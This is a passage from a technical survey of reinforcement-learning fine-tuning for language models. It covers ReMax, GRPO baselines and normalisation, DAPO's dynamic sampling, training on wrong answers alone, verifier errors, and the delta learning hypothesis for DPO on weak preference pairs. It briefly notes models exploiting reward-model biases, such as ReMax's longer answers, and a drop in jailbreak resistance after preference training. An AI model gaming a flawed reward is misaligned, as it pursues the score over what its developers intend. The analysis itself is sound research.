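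On Llama2-7B, ReMax and PPO reached the same average reward (5.13). GPT-4 preferred ReMax's answers to PPO's on 63.6% of 805 test prompts. However, ReMax's answers were longer on the training task (178 tokens versus 132 for PPO's), so the win rate may partly reflect a preference for longer answers.

Li and colleagues prove that the greedy baseline reduces the variance of the update, but their proof covers only a choice between two single-token responses where the better one has a probability of at most one half. Even then, the result can fail if one reward is positive and the other is negative. For example, if the rewards are 1 and −1 and the better response has a probability of 0.4, subtracting the greedy response's reward of −1 raises the variance from 0.02 to 0.69.

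### The group average as the baseline

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, also does without the second network. It samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt and compares each with the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

Suppose the greedy response scores 0.8 and three samples score 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3.

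| Sample's reward | Minus greedy reward (0.8) | Minus group average (0.5) | Group average, then divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −0.1 | +0.2 | +1.22 |
| 0.5 | −0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −0.5 | −0.2 | −1.22 |

The two baselines give the first sample, whose reward is 0.7, opposite signs. It is worse than the greedy response, but making it more probable still raises the policy's average reward if that average is below 0.7. For example, if the policy gives the greedy response a probability of 0.4 and each of the others 0.2, its average reward is 0.62. Raising the first sample's log-weight by 0.5 lifts the average to 0.63, because the added probability comes from the other three responses, which together average 0.6.

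The greedy baseline seems to block this improvement, since it pushes the 0.7 response down every time the policy samples it. On average, though, the response still gains:

- When the policy samples the 0.7 response, the update changes its log-weight by −0.08 (per unit of step size).
- When the policy samples the 0.5 or the 0.3 response, the update pushes that response down and the others up, which adds 0.06 or 0.10 to the log-weight of the 0.7 response.
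- When the policy samples the greedy response, the advantage is zero and nothing changes.

The total, weighted by the sampling probabilities, is $-0.016 + 0.012 + 0.020 = +0.016$. The group average gives the same direction, as the one-line proof requires. Rennie and colleagues argue that the greedy baseline forces the model to improve its greedy output, but their own proof shows that it can't do this through the average update.

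The cancellation works only when the alternatives are sampled from the policy itself. If they come from users or another model and all score below 0.8, training with the greedy baseline only lowers the probability of text that the policy would rarely write. This teaches the policy little and causes squeezing, as a reversed DPO pair does.

Captioning researchers have also moved away from the greedy baseline. *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training* (Luo, 2020) reports better results with a different baseline and no extra computation, and *Towards Retrieval-Augmented Architectures for Image Captioning* (2024) uses the average reward of the sampled captions as its baseline.

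Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that including the scored response's own reward in the group average only multiplies the advantage by $(G-1)/G$, compared with averaging just the other responses, though it appears to break the condition in the proof. In the example, the 0.7 sample is 0.3 above the other two samples' average of 0.4, and its advantage is two-thirds of that, or 0.2.

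### What dividing by the standard deviation changes

Dividing by the standard deviation does change what the policy learns, because it gives a near-tie as much weight as a clear difference. If the three samples scored 0.52, 0.50 and 0.48, the advantages would again be +1.22, 0 and −1.22. On prompts where all the samples are about equally good, the policy therefore learns largely from the judge's noise.

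Much of the research on GRPO uses tasks such as mathematics, where an automatic checker (a *verifier*) marks each answer right or wrong. Bay and Yearick prove that if $k$ of $G$ answers are right, the update for the prompt is

$$g = \sigma\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

where $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ are the average gradients of the log-probabilities of the right and wrong answers. Without the division, the factor is $\sigma^2$ instead of $\sigma$. With eight samples, a prompt that the model gets right once then counts 44% as much as one it gets right four times, and GRPO raises this to 66%.

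The division therefore shifts training toward prompts that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. On Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates, Bay and Yearick calculate that the division raises these prompts' share of the total gradient from 13.9% to 24.7%.

### Groups without reward differences

When every response in a group gets the same reward, each reward equals the average, and the formula for the advantage divides zero by zero. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) follows standard implementations in setting the result to zero. This applies the no-update rule to prompts the model always answers correctly without an extra step, but it also prevents updates on prompts the model always fails.

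A zero advantage can still produce an update, because many versions of GRPO also penalise the policy for moving away from the reference model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) collected 190 problems that a small Qwen model had either solved in all 512 attempts or failed in all 512. During training on these problems, the penalty dominated the updates. The penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model but doesn't teach it anything about the problems.

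If the model answers a prompt correctly with probability $p$, the chance that all $G$ rewards are equal is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

With eight samples, this is 0.8% at $p = 0.5$, 43% at $p = 0.9$ and 92% at $p = 0.99$. Bay and Yearick put the average across Big-Math at 44%.

A weak model has the same problem in reverse. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) tried to train a model of about one billion parameters on school mathematics, where it answered only 0.08% of questions correctly. At that rate, 99.4% of groups of eight contain no right answer. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised the success rate to 18.3%, enough for about 80% of groups to contain both right and wrong answers. (Both figures treat all questions as equally hard. Differences in difficulty would make more groups uniform.)

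### Dynamic sampling and other remedies

*DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) discards uniform groups, in which the answers are all right or all wrong. Its *dynamic sampling* keeps drawing prompts until the batch is filled with groups that have both right and wrong answers. Without this step, each batch would contain fewer useful prompts as the model improves, and the updates would become noisier.

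Qwen2.5-32B trained with plain GRPO scored 30% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Four other changes raised the score to 42%, and adding dynamic sampling raised it to 50%, the largest gain from any single change. But AIME has only 30 problems, so 8 points is between two and three problems, even though the score was averaged over 32 runs of the test. Dynamic sampling was added last, so its effect without the other changes is unknown.

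If 44% of groups are uniform, filling a batch takes about 1.8 times as many prompts. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) warns about this extra computation, but Yu and colleagues found that total training time barely changed because the model needed fewer steps. *LEEPS* (2026) tries to avoid the extra computation by predicting, before sampling any responses, which prompts will give mixed results.

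Other methods try to learn from the uniform groups instead of discarding them. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) added four such methods to the same GRPO pipeline and trained Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters.

| Method | Signal it adds | Result compared with GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| RL-ZVP | Advantages based on the model's uncertainty at each token | About the same |
| LENS | A larger penalty for wrong answers the model was confident in | About the same |
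| ReLIFT | Supervised training on a teacher's solutions to the hardest questions | Better on images, worse on text and video |
| RSTG | A teacher's guidance on all-wrong groups, plus its correct solutions | Better on images, worse on text and video |

These results come from a paper that proposes a competing method. That method beat all four in every column, but the paper's tuning may have favoured it. Still, the results give little reason to expect large gains from uniform groups. The teacher-based methods also need a stronger model, which a developer of a leading model lacks.

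Some prompts stay hard even when they produce usable groups. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) examined 156 prompts on which a model improved slowly. These prompts produced a usable group in 2.14 training steps per run on average, compared with 3.13 for prompts that the model learned. But 22% of the slow prompts had at least as many usable groups as the average learned prompt, so a lack of reward differences can't fully explain the slow improvement.

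### Learning from failures alone

A fixed baseline can provide a training signal even when every answer in a group is wrong. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) gave each wrong answer an advantage of −1 and ignored the right ones. They had to switch off the usual normalisation because it would have turned a set of identical −1s into zeros. They also trained a model on right answers alone, with an advantage of +1.

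The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B after training on 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset. Pass@$k$ is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct, so Pass@256 is high only if the model can still solve hard problems in at least one of many different attempts.

| Training | MATH, Pass@1 | MATH, Pass@256 | AIME 2025, Pass@1 | AIME 2025, Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
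| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both, right answers weighted 0.1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Training on wrong answers alone raised single-attempt accuracy on MATH almost as much as GRPO did, without lowering Pass@256. Training on right answers alone lowered Pass@256 by 5.7 points. The AIME differences at 256 attempts are only one to four problems, so the MATH results are stronger evidence. Output entropy, a measure of variety, stayed close to the untrained model's after training on wrong answers alone, fell sharply after training on right answers alone, and fell by an intermediate amount with GRPO.

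This contrast is surprising because the two kinds of training have the same average update. Lowering the total probability of wrong answers is the same as raising the total probability of right ones. Training only on wrong answers sets the baseline to the reward of a correct answer, as the greedy baseline does when the greedy answer is correct. The difference must come from noise or from practical details such as limits on the size of each update.

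Noise could plausibly explain the loss of variety. Suppose a model gives two correct answers, each half of the time. If training rewards correct answers, whichever one the model samples becomes more probable, so it is more likely to be sampled and rewarded again. Neither answer has an advantage on average, but chance can eventually eliminate one of them. If training only penalises wrong answers, sampling a correct answer doesn't reinforce it over the other.

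Penalising a common wrong answer also spreads probability to the alternatives. In the earlier squeezing example, a step against the rarest of three responses made the most common one even more probable. The same step against the most common response changes the probabilities from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.44, 0.44 and 0.12. The mistakes in a policy's own samples are mostly its common ones, so penalising them tends to preserve variety better than penalising text from other sources that the policy rarely produces.

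Zhu and colleagues report that performance declined after hundreds of steps of training on wrong answers alone, but not when they also gave right answers a small weight. They tested only Qwen models, which were already strong at mathematics. If a model rarely produces good answers, suppressing its mistakes is less likely to lead it to one.

### When the reward is wrong

Subtracting a baseline from the reward avoids assigned labels, but the result still depends on the judge. If the judge gives 0.9 to the sample really worth 0.3, its advantage becomes +0.1 with the greedy baseline and +0.2 with the group average. The worst of the three samples is then the only one with a positive advantage.

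An error in the greedy response's score does less harm here than in a preference pair. Suppose the judge gives it 0.4 instead of 0.8, so that the advantages become +0.3, +0.1 and −0.1. Every advantage has risen by 0.4, and this shift cancels out over many samples from the policy. In a preference pair, the same error would mark a worse response as chosen, and its effect would not cancel out.

Consistent errors in the samples' scores don't cancel out. Li and colleagues suspect that ReMax's long answers come from a bias in the preference data used to train the reward model, and they don't solve the problem of models exploiting reward errors. Yu and colleagues had a similar problem with a rule that penalised any answer cut off at the length limit, even if its reasoning was sound. Leaving these answers out of the loss raised the AIME score from 30% to 36%.

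Verifier errors have their largest effect on groups whose answers should all have received the same reward. If a verifier accepts one of eight incorrect answers, GRPO gives that answer an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others −0.38. If GRPO didn't divide by the group's standard deviation, the accepted answer would get only +0.88.

Dynamic sampling makes these errors more common in the training data. Suppose 44% of groups are truly uniform and the verifier misjudges 2% of answers. About 15% of the uniform groups will contain at least one error and look mixed. Dynamic sampling discards the correctly marked uniform groups and keeps the misjudged ones, so about one in ten of the remaining groups has no real difference in quality between its answers. Rechecking groups in which only one answer is marked differently from the rest would catch most of these cases.

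## When pairs weaker than the model still improve it

If none of the five alternative news summaries beats the 8-point draft, the pipeline can still pair the alternatives with each other. "7 over 3" is in the right order, even though the policy already writes better summaries than either. Geng and colleagues propose that such pairs can improve the policy. They call this the delta learning hypothesis, after the difference (delta) in quality between the two responses. It has two conditions:

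1. The chosen response is no better than what the model can already produce, so supervised fine-tuning on it doesn't help and may hurt.
2. Preference training on the pair makes the model better than the chosen response.

The hypothesis claims that such pairs exist, which is much weaker than claiming that every correctly ordered pair helps.

### Weak pairs, in order and reversed

For the first test, Geng and colleagues removed every UltraFeedback response written by a model rated near or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on Chatbot Arena. In each remaining pair, both responses came from models weaker than the Llamas, but a judge had preferred one to the other. The table shows average scores on eight benchmarks.

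| Training | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 63.9 |
| Supervised, on the chosen responses | 54.0 | 56.1 |
| DPO, on the pairs | 59.0 | 64.5 |

The 8B model gains only 0.6 points, and more than half of that comes from IFEval. The 8.4-point gap between two ways of using the same chosen responses is much harder to dismiss.

The second test defined utility as the number of bold section headings in a response, which is easy to measure. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 headings on average before training. Supervised fine-tuning on responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs in which a response with three headings was preferred to one with two raised it to 81.1, and the model began to turn almost every word into a heading. Reversing the preference in these pairs cut the average to 1.1, and training on pairs in which both responses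 had three headings left it at 6.1.

The model learned to use more headings rather than to write exactly three, so it went past three. That is a success if headings are the goal, but the model would presumably also increase a feature that only accompanies good responses by accident.

The third test used ordinary quality. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 50,000 prompts, and so did its smaller sibling, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

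| Training of the 8B model | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 63.9 |
| Supervised, on its own responses | 62.7 |
| DPO, its own responses over the 3B model's | 64.3 |
| DPO, the 3B model's responses over its own | 63.2 |

In the last row, the 8B model's own response was the rejected one on every prompt, which is close to the mistake of always preferring an alternative to the current response. The score fell by 0.7 points, less than it fell after supervised fine-tuning on the model's own responses. But the 3B model sometimes writes the better answer, so some of these pairs were correct, and its other answers may have been only slightly worse. Alternatives from a weaker source could lower the score more. Differences of about a point may also be partly noise.

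### Matching a recipe with stronger supervision

Geng and colleagues then tried weak pairs in a full-scale training recipe. Tülu 3, an open recipe for models with 8 billion or more parameters, collects responses from models with up to 72 billion parameters and has GPT-4o rank them, at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the recipe's prompts and its starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, but took the chosen responses from one small model and the rejected ones from the next smaller model in the same family, without using a judge to compare them.

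| Preference data | Chosen model's own score | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | several models | 63.0 |

These scores are averages over eleven benchmarks. The best weak dataset matched the original, and the results were also nearly equal in a similar comparison starting from OLMo-2-7B-SFT (55.0 against 54.8). When GPT-4o relabelled the best weak dataset, it disagreed with the size rule on about a fifth of the pairs, yet training on its labels gave an average of 62.9. This suggests that either label errors at that rate did little harm here, or GPT-4o's labels had about as many errors as the size rule's.

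The averages make the chosen models look weaker than they were. Qwen 2.5 3B scored 63.1 on the MATH benchmark, about twice the starting model's 31.2. The trained model gained most on AlpacaEval, MATH and TruthfulQA, and Qwen 2.5 3B was already ahead of the starting model on all three. Some of the improvement could therefore be ordinary learning from a better model. IFEval is a cleaner example of improvement from weaker responses, since Qwen 2.5 3B scored 64.0, below the starting model's 71.3, and the trained model scored 78.6.

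The same caution applies to the 1.5B dataset, whose chosen model was 11.4 points weaker on average but better at MATH. MATH accounted for almost 40% of the total gain. Without it, the average gain falls to about 1.4 points over the other ten benchmarks.

A pair that is in the right order for one purpose can also be in the wrong order for another. Training on pairs that favor Qwen 3B's responses over Qwen 1.5B's lowered the model's score for resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) from 90.1 to 74.7. Qwen 3B is easier to jailbreak than Qwen 1.5B, so favoring the larger model meant favoring the worse one on this measure. That probably explains only part of the drop, because the original Tülu 3 pairs also lowered the score, to 79.1, and the Llama pairs lowered it to 82.0 even though Llama 3B resists jailbreaks better than Llama 1B.

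### How large a gap, and how good a chosen response

Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets, one for each pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models, to separate the effect of the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses from the effect of the chosen response's own quality. GPT-4o rated a sample of each model's responses from 1 to 5. Results improved as the average gap grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off.

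The chosen responses had to reach a minimum quality, though the experiments show only roughly where it lies. Chosen responses from the 1.5B model gave a smaller gain than expected from the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses. Those from the 3B model, which was about as good as the model being trained, gave nearly the full benefit, and larger models added little. The comparison slightly favours the larger models because Geng and colleagues took the best result for each chosen model, and the 72B model could be paired with six other models while the 1.5B model could be paired with only one.

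This seems to contradict Pan and colleagues, who found that the quality of the chosen response matters most. Much of the disagreement may come from the choice of benchmark. Pan and colleagues' clearest result was on AlpacaEval, where Geng and colleagues' models also differed widely. They scored 15.8 with chosen responses from Qwen 1.5B, 24.9 with Llama 3B and 36.1 with Qwen 3B. Averaging over eleven benchmarks hides most of these differences.

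Training on two of the 21 datasets left the model worse than no preference training. In these datasets, the chosen responses came from the 72B model and the rejected ones from the 32B or 14B model, so the chosen responses were better on average. During training, both the chosen and rejected responses became less likely. Geng and colleagues suspect this is especially harmful when both responses are much better than the model's own, because training then discourages good behaviour.

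### The logistic-regression theorem

Why should the difference between two weak sources help a stronger model? Geng and colleagues prove a result for a simple classifier. Inputs $x$ are random vectors with $d$ independent, normally distributed entries, and the correct label is 1 when $\langle\theta^*, x\rangle \ge 0$ and 0 otherwise. A model with parameters $\theta$ uses the same rule with its own vector. Its accuracy depends only on $\alpha$, the cosine of the angle between $\theta$ and $\theta^*$:

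$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{\arccos \alpha}{\pi}$$

A "student" with cosine $\alpha_0$ trains on labels from two "teachers". The loss raises the probability of the stronger teacher's label and lowers that of the weaker teacher's, so an input has no effect when the teachers agree. With all the vectors scaled to length 1, the average update is proportional to $\theta_c - \theta_r$, where $c$ is the teacher whose label is chosen and $r$ the one whose label is rejected. Each vector has a part along $\theta^*$ and an error part $e$ at right angles to it. The update's part along $\theta^*$ is $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$, which is positive however weak the teachers are. Training improves the student if this outweighs the error:

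$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) \;>\; \alpha_0\,\langle e_0,\, e_c - e_r\rangle$$

The right-hand side is large only when the difference between the teachers' errors points the same way as the student's error. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles to each other, so the right-hand side is close to zero for most pairs of teachers. In Geng and colleagues' example, the student is 80% accurate and the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such teacher pairs can improve the student.

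The proof doesn't require every pair to be in the right order. If the teachers' errors are unrelated, they disagree on about 44% of inputs in this example, and the weaker teacher is right in 39% of those cases. Training still works because the wrong-direction pairs are a minority and their errors are unrelated to the student's.

The guaranteed improvement can be tiny, though. In the example, when all three error parts are exactly at right angles, stopping training at the best point raises the student's accuracy from 80.0% to 80.2%. Training for much longer lowers it toward 57%, below either teacher's accuracy. Stronger students are also harder to improve. For a 95% accurate student with the same teachers, the formula behind the 2,000 figure requires about 480,000 dimensions.

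This model is also unreliable for judging reversed pairs. Suppose the 70% teacher's label is always chosen and the student's own label is always rejected. Most of the informative pairs are then in the wrong direction, but the same geometry still lets the student improve to 81.8%, because mixing two classifiers with unrelated errors cancels some of them. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, however, got worse when trained on such pairs. The theorem shows that weak pairs can help in principle, but it leaves out whatever made those reversed pairs harmful.

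### Pairs in which both answers are wrong

In *Varying Shades of Wrong*, Yao, Ding and colleagues (2024) trained models on pairs of wrong answers. If the shortest path through a network has length 5, for example, an answer of 8 is less wrong than 11. The four tasks were shortest paths, factual puzzles, short biographies and common-sense questions. The researchers had language models answer each question ten times, removed the correct answers, and had a judge without access to the solution pick the less wrong answer in each pair.

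Judges had difficulty ranking the answers in each pair. GPT-3.5 was right in 49% of direct comparisons, no better than guessing. Its accuracy rose to 59% when it scored the answers separately and the pipeline kept only the tenth of pairs with the largest score gaps. The best accuracy Yao and colleagues report is 70.9%, meaning about three in ten pairs were still ranked in the wrong order.

They then trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 4,000 pairs at a time. In the best cases, the share of correct answers rose by 7.0% and the remaining wrong answers were 9.0% less wrong by the task's own measure. Each test set had at most about 60 questions.

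On a problem the model nearly always fails, its current response is wrong too, so even a wrong alternative may be an improvement if it is less wrong. Yao and colleagues' results are therefore most relevant to prompts the model handles poorly, while the assumption that an alternative beats the current response fails mostly on prompts it handles well.

In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) extended delta learning to models that write out long chains of reasoning. They trained Nemotron-8B on mathematics with pairs of answers from two weaker models, s1-7B and s1-3B, always labelling the s1-7B answer as chosen. This worked about as well as pairs from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, whose answers a verifier had marked right or wrong. Supervised fine-tuning on the s1-7B answers made the model worse.

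A second experiment is harder to explain with the theory. Lee and colleagues sampled right and wrong answers from Nemotron-4B and paired them in all four possible ways. The model scored about 71.1% on mathematics before training and between 71.9% and 73.0% after it. Training it to prefer right answers to wrong ones raised the score most, but even training it to prefer wrong answers to right ones raised it.

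Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the training signal comes from the quality of the reasoning, which a final answer doesn't capture. In another experiment, they had a language model rate the reasoning in answers from s1-32B and s1-3B. Training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest differences in quality worked about as well as training on all 16,500, and differences in how well each step followed from the last were the most reliable guide for choosing pairs. But this doesn't explain why wrong-over-right pairs helped, unless the wrong answers were better reasoned. Training on any of these pairs may also have helped in a more general way, such as by adjusting the format or length of the answers. A run with randomly ordered pairs would help separate the two explanations.

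### Larger-over-smaller pairs in practice

*Olmo 3* also applies the idea to a reasoning model. Its developers gave 200,000 prompts to two reasoning models, Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B, and always labelled the 32B answer as chosen. They cite SmolLM3 as a precedent for both using preference training on a reasoning model and pairing models of different ability. The table shows average scores on ten benchmarks.

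| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B (chosen) | 83.2 |
| Qwen3 0.6B (rejected) | 35.1 |
| Olmo 3 7B before this stage | 70.3 |
| After supervised training on the chosen answers | 64.5 |
| After DPO on the pairs | 72.9 |

This is evidence that pairs can help where imitation fails, but the chosen responses came from a stronger model. Qwen3 32B scored higher than the Olmo model on all ten benchmarks. The first condition of the hypothesis conflates responses that are no better than the model's with responses that don't help when imitated, and these were only the second kind. The developers suspect imitation failed because the model had already trained on better reasoning examples than Qwen3 32B's. Imitation could also fail because a small model can't reproduce a larger one's reasoning, or because training on a new style disrupts behavior that already works.

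DPO also left the model with a better starting point for reinforcement learning. After the same 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the model scored 74.1 with DPO beforehand and 71.9 without it, in a single evaluation of each version.

DPO on the same pairs at first lowered the accuracy of at least one later model, described in *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026). That model was a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each piece of text to a few specialised parts of the network. The same recipe had caused no such drop in a conventional model. After the developers switched off the two mechanisms that balance work between the experts, DPO improved helpfulness without harming reasoning. The training setup therefore probably caused the drop, rather than the pairs.

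Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, report a more serious failure. They kept the prompts from an existing preference dataset but replaced its responses, which came from many models and were labeled by a judge, with size-rule pairs. They tried five model pairs, including Qwen3 32B over 0.6B and Gemma 2 27B over 9B. The table shows the change in average score on seven benchmarks.

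| Model trained | Many models, judged | One pair, size rule (average of five) | Nine models, ranked by benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | +3.18 | +0.55 | +1.45 |
| Gemma2-2B-it | +3.83 | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5-4B-Chat | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.06 |

The judged data also did far better on OLMo2-1B-SFT, the model for which its developers had designed it (+4.80 against −0.14 on four benchmarks).

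Curci and colleagues blame features that identify the model that wrote a response and have nothing to do with its quality. If the larger model uses a feature in a share $p_c$ of its responses and the smaller one in a share $p_r$, a rule that looks only at this feature finds the chosen response with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

For example, if the larger model uses bold text in 90% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, guessing from bold text which model wrote an answer is right 80% of the time. More data from the same two models doesn't weaken this shortcut, but mixing data from many models does, as long as the feature isn't itself linked to quality. On school mathematics problems, a simple classifier using only formatting could separate one pair of models perfectly. The bold-heading experiment shows what DPO can do with such a difference.

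This explanation is plausible, and the partial recovery with nine models supports it. But Curci and colleagues didn't remove the formatting differences and retrain, so they haven't shown that those differences caused the poor results. The judged dataset also contained different responses, so its advantage may not come from its labels alone. Training on the size-rule pairs was very sensitive to the learning rate, and for some runs the researchers never tried the lower rates that later worked better.

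Length may explain part of the conflict with the earlier success. In Curci and colleagues' Qwen pairs, the chosen response was longer about 82% of the time. In Geng and colleagues' best dataset, the chosen responses were shorter on average (709 tokens against 777), so training on it would not simply reward longer answers. Length can't be the whole explanation, because two OLMo pairs with almost no length difference also did poorly.

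Most of the chosen responses in these experiments came from models larger than the one being trained. The failure is therefore evidence against relying on the size rule with a single pair of models, but it doesn't show whether weak but correctly ordered pairs can help.

### Order and quality level

These results help explain how a pair's order and the quality of its chosen response combine. Suppose the policy's news summaries now average 8.

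| Pair | Order | Chosen response | Likely effect of DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 over 8 | Right | Above the policy's average | Helps |
| 7 over 3 | Right | Slightly below | Can help, because the gap is large |
| 4 over 3 | Right | Far below | Little benefit, possibly harm |
| 7 over 8 | Wrong | Slightly below | Harms |

Filtered DPO deletes a pair when the policy writes something better than the chosen response, so it would usually remove the last three pairs. It is right to delete "7 over 8", but Geng and colleagues' results suggest that "7 over 3" is useful. Morimura and colleagues nevertheless found that their filter helped, and several differences between the experiments could explain this.

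One is that their datasets varied the gap between chosen and rejected responses along with the quality. If quality is normally distributed, the average gap is 1.1 standard deviations in their low-quality pairs (the better of two samples over the worse) and 1.9 in their high-quality pairs (the best of sixteen over a random other). Removing pairs with poor chosen responses therefore also removed many pairs with small gaps, which Geng and colleagues found less useful regardless of quality.

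Morimura and colleagues also used small policies, with at most 2.8 billion parameters, which may have been less able to learn the general direction of improvement from two mediocre texts. They made several passes through the Anthropic data, while the Olmo developers made one and found that stopping early was important. Long training is risky with weak pairs because the model can keep exaggerating the difference between the two responses after doing so stops helping. Finally, they measured success with a reward model, while Geng and colleagues mostly used benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. Training on weak pairs might improve a model's reasoning while lowering the score a reward model gives its answers.

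So there is still a case for filtering out pairs when the chosen response is far below the policy's level or only slightly better than the rejected one. The case is weak when the chosen response is close to the policy's level and much better than the rejected one.

The results for anchored preference optimization (APO) are easier to reconcile with gains from weak pairs, because APO-down keeps those pairs and lowers the probability of both responses. Supervised fine-tuning on weak chosen responses caused large drops in performance, which supports the idea behind APO-down that raising the probability of such text is harmful. But ordinary DPO also improved the Llama models on weak UltraFeedback pairs, so APO-down is at most a refinement for these pairs. Like DPO, it needs the better response in each pair to be labeled as chosen.

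The Olmo experiment complicates the rule for choosing between the two versions of APO. Qwen3 32B scored 12.9 points higher than the model being trained, so the rule would select APO-zero, which raises the probability of the chosen response. Yet imitating those responses lowered the model's score by 5.8 points. A short supervised run on a sample of the chosen responses may therefore be a better guide than the two models' benchmark scores. A more direct test would be to train one policy on the same weak pairs with DPO, with APO-down and with the filter, each once with the pairs in the right order and once with them reversed.
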